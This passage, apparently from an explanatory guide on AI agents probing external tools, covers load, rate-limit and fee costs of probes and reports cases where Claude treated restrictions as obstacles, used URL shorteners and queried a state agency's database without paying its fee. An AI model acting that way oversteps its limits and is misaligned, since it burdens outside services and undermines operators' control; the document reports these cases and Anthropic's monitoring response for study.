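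These cases call for different remedies. A sandbox or a block on live forms can contain an agent that is trying things out. An agent that treats restrictions as obstacles also has to learn when to stop, because it may try to work around the sandbox too. Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. According to Park, Anthropic also thinks some failures might not have occurred if the tasks had specified the target, the permitted actions and the limits of network access.

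*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs. The cases therefore show what can go wrong but cannot be used to estimate p for the decision rule. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such actions. It reports that the new tools blocked every case it described.

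### Load, fees and rate limits

Even read-only probes use computers that other people have to run. According to Park, Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds to thousands of times. If an agent sends 20 probes to a small museum's website in each of 1,000 runs, the museum receives 20,000 requests. Claude used URL shorteners, and the operator of one of them, the free service da.gd, contacted Anthropic about the activity.

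Probes can also use up a call limit shared with other users. Suppose the shop's agents may make 1,000 calls an hour to a delivery company. STE can make up to 240 calls per tool, so exploring four tools could use 960 of them and leave 40 for customers. A separate account for exploration would prevent this, if the delivery company permits one. Agents also have to count retries towards the total.

Fees depend on how often the agent repeats its checks. A full ProbeID check can take 512 calls, which would cost $10.24 at a hypothetical price of two cents per call. Running it before each of 100 daily tasks would cost $1,024 a day, so checking once a day may make more sense for a tool that rarely changes.

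The decision rule should include both these costs and the cost to the provider in c. If a probe reveals that a tool charges a fee or requires a token the agent doesn't have, the agent can record the requirement and ask its operator whether to pay. Rijo describes one of Anthropic's cases, in which Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.
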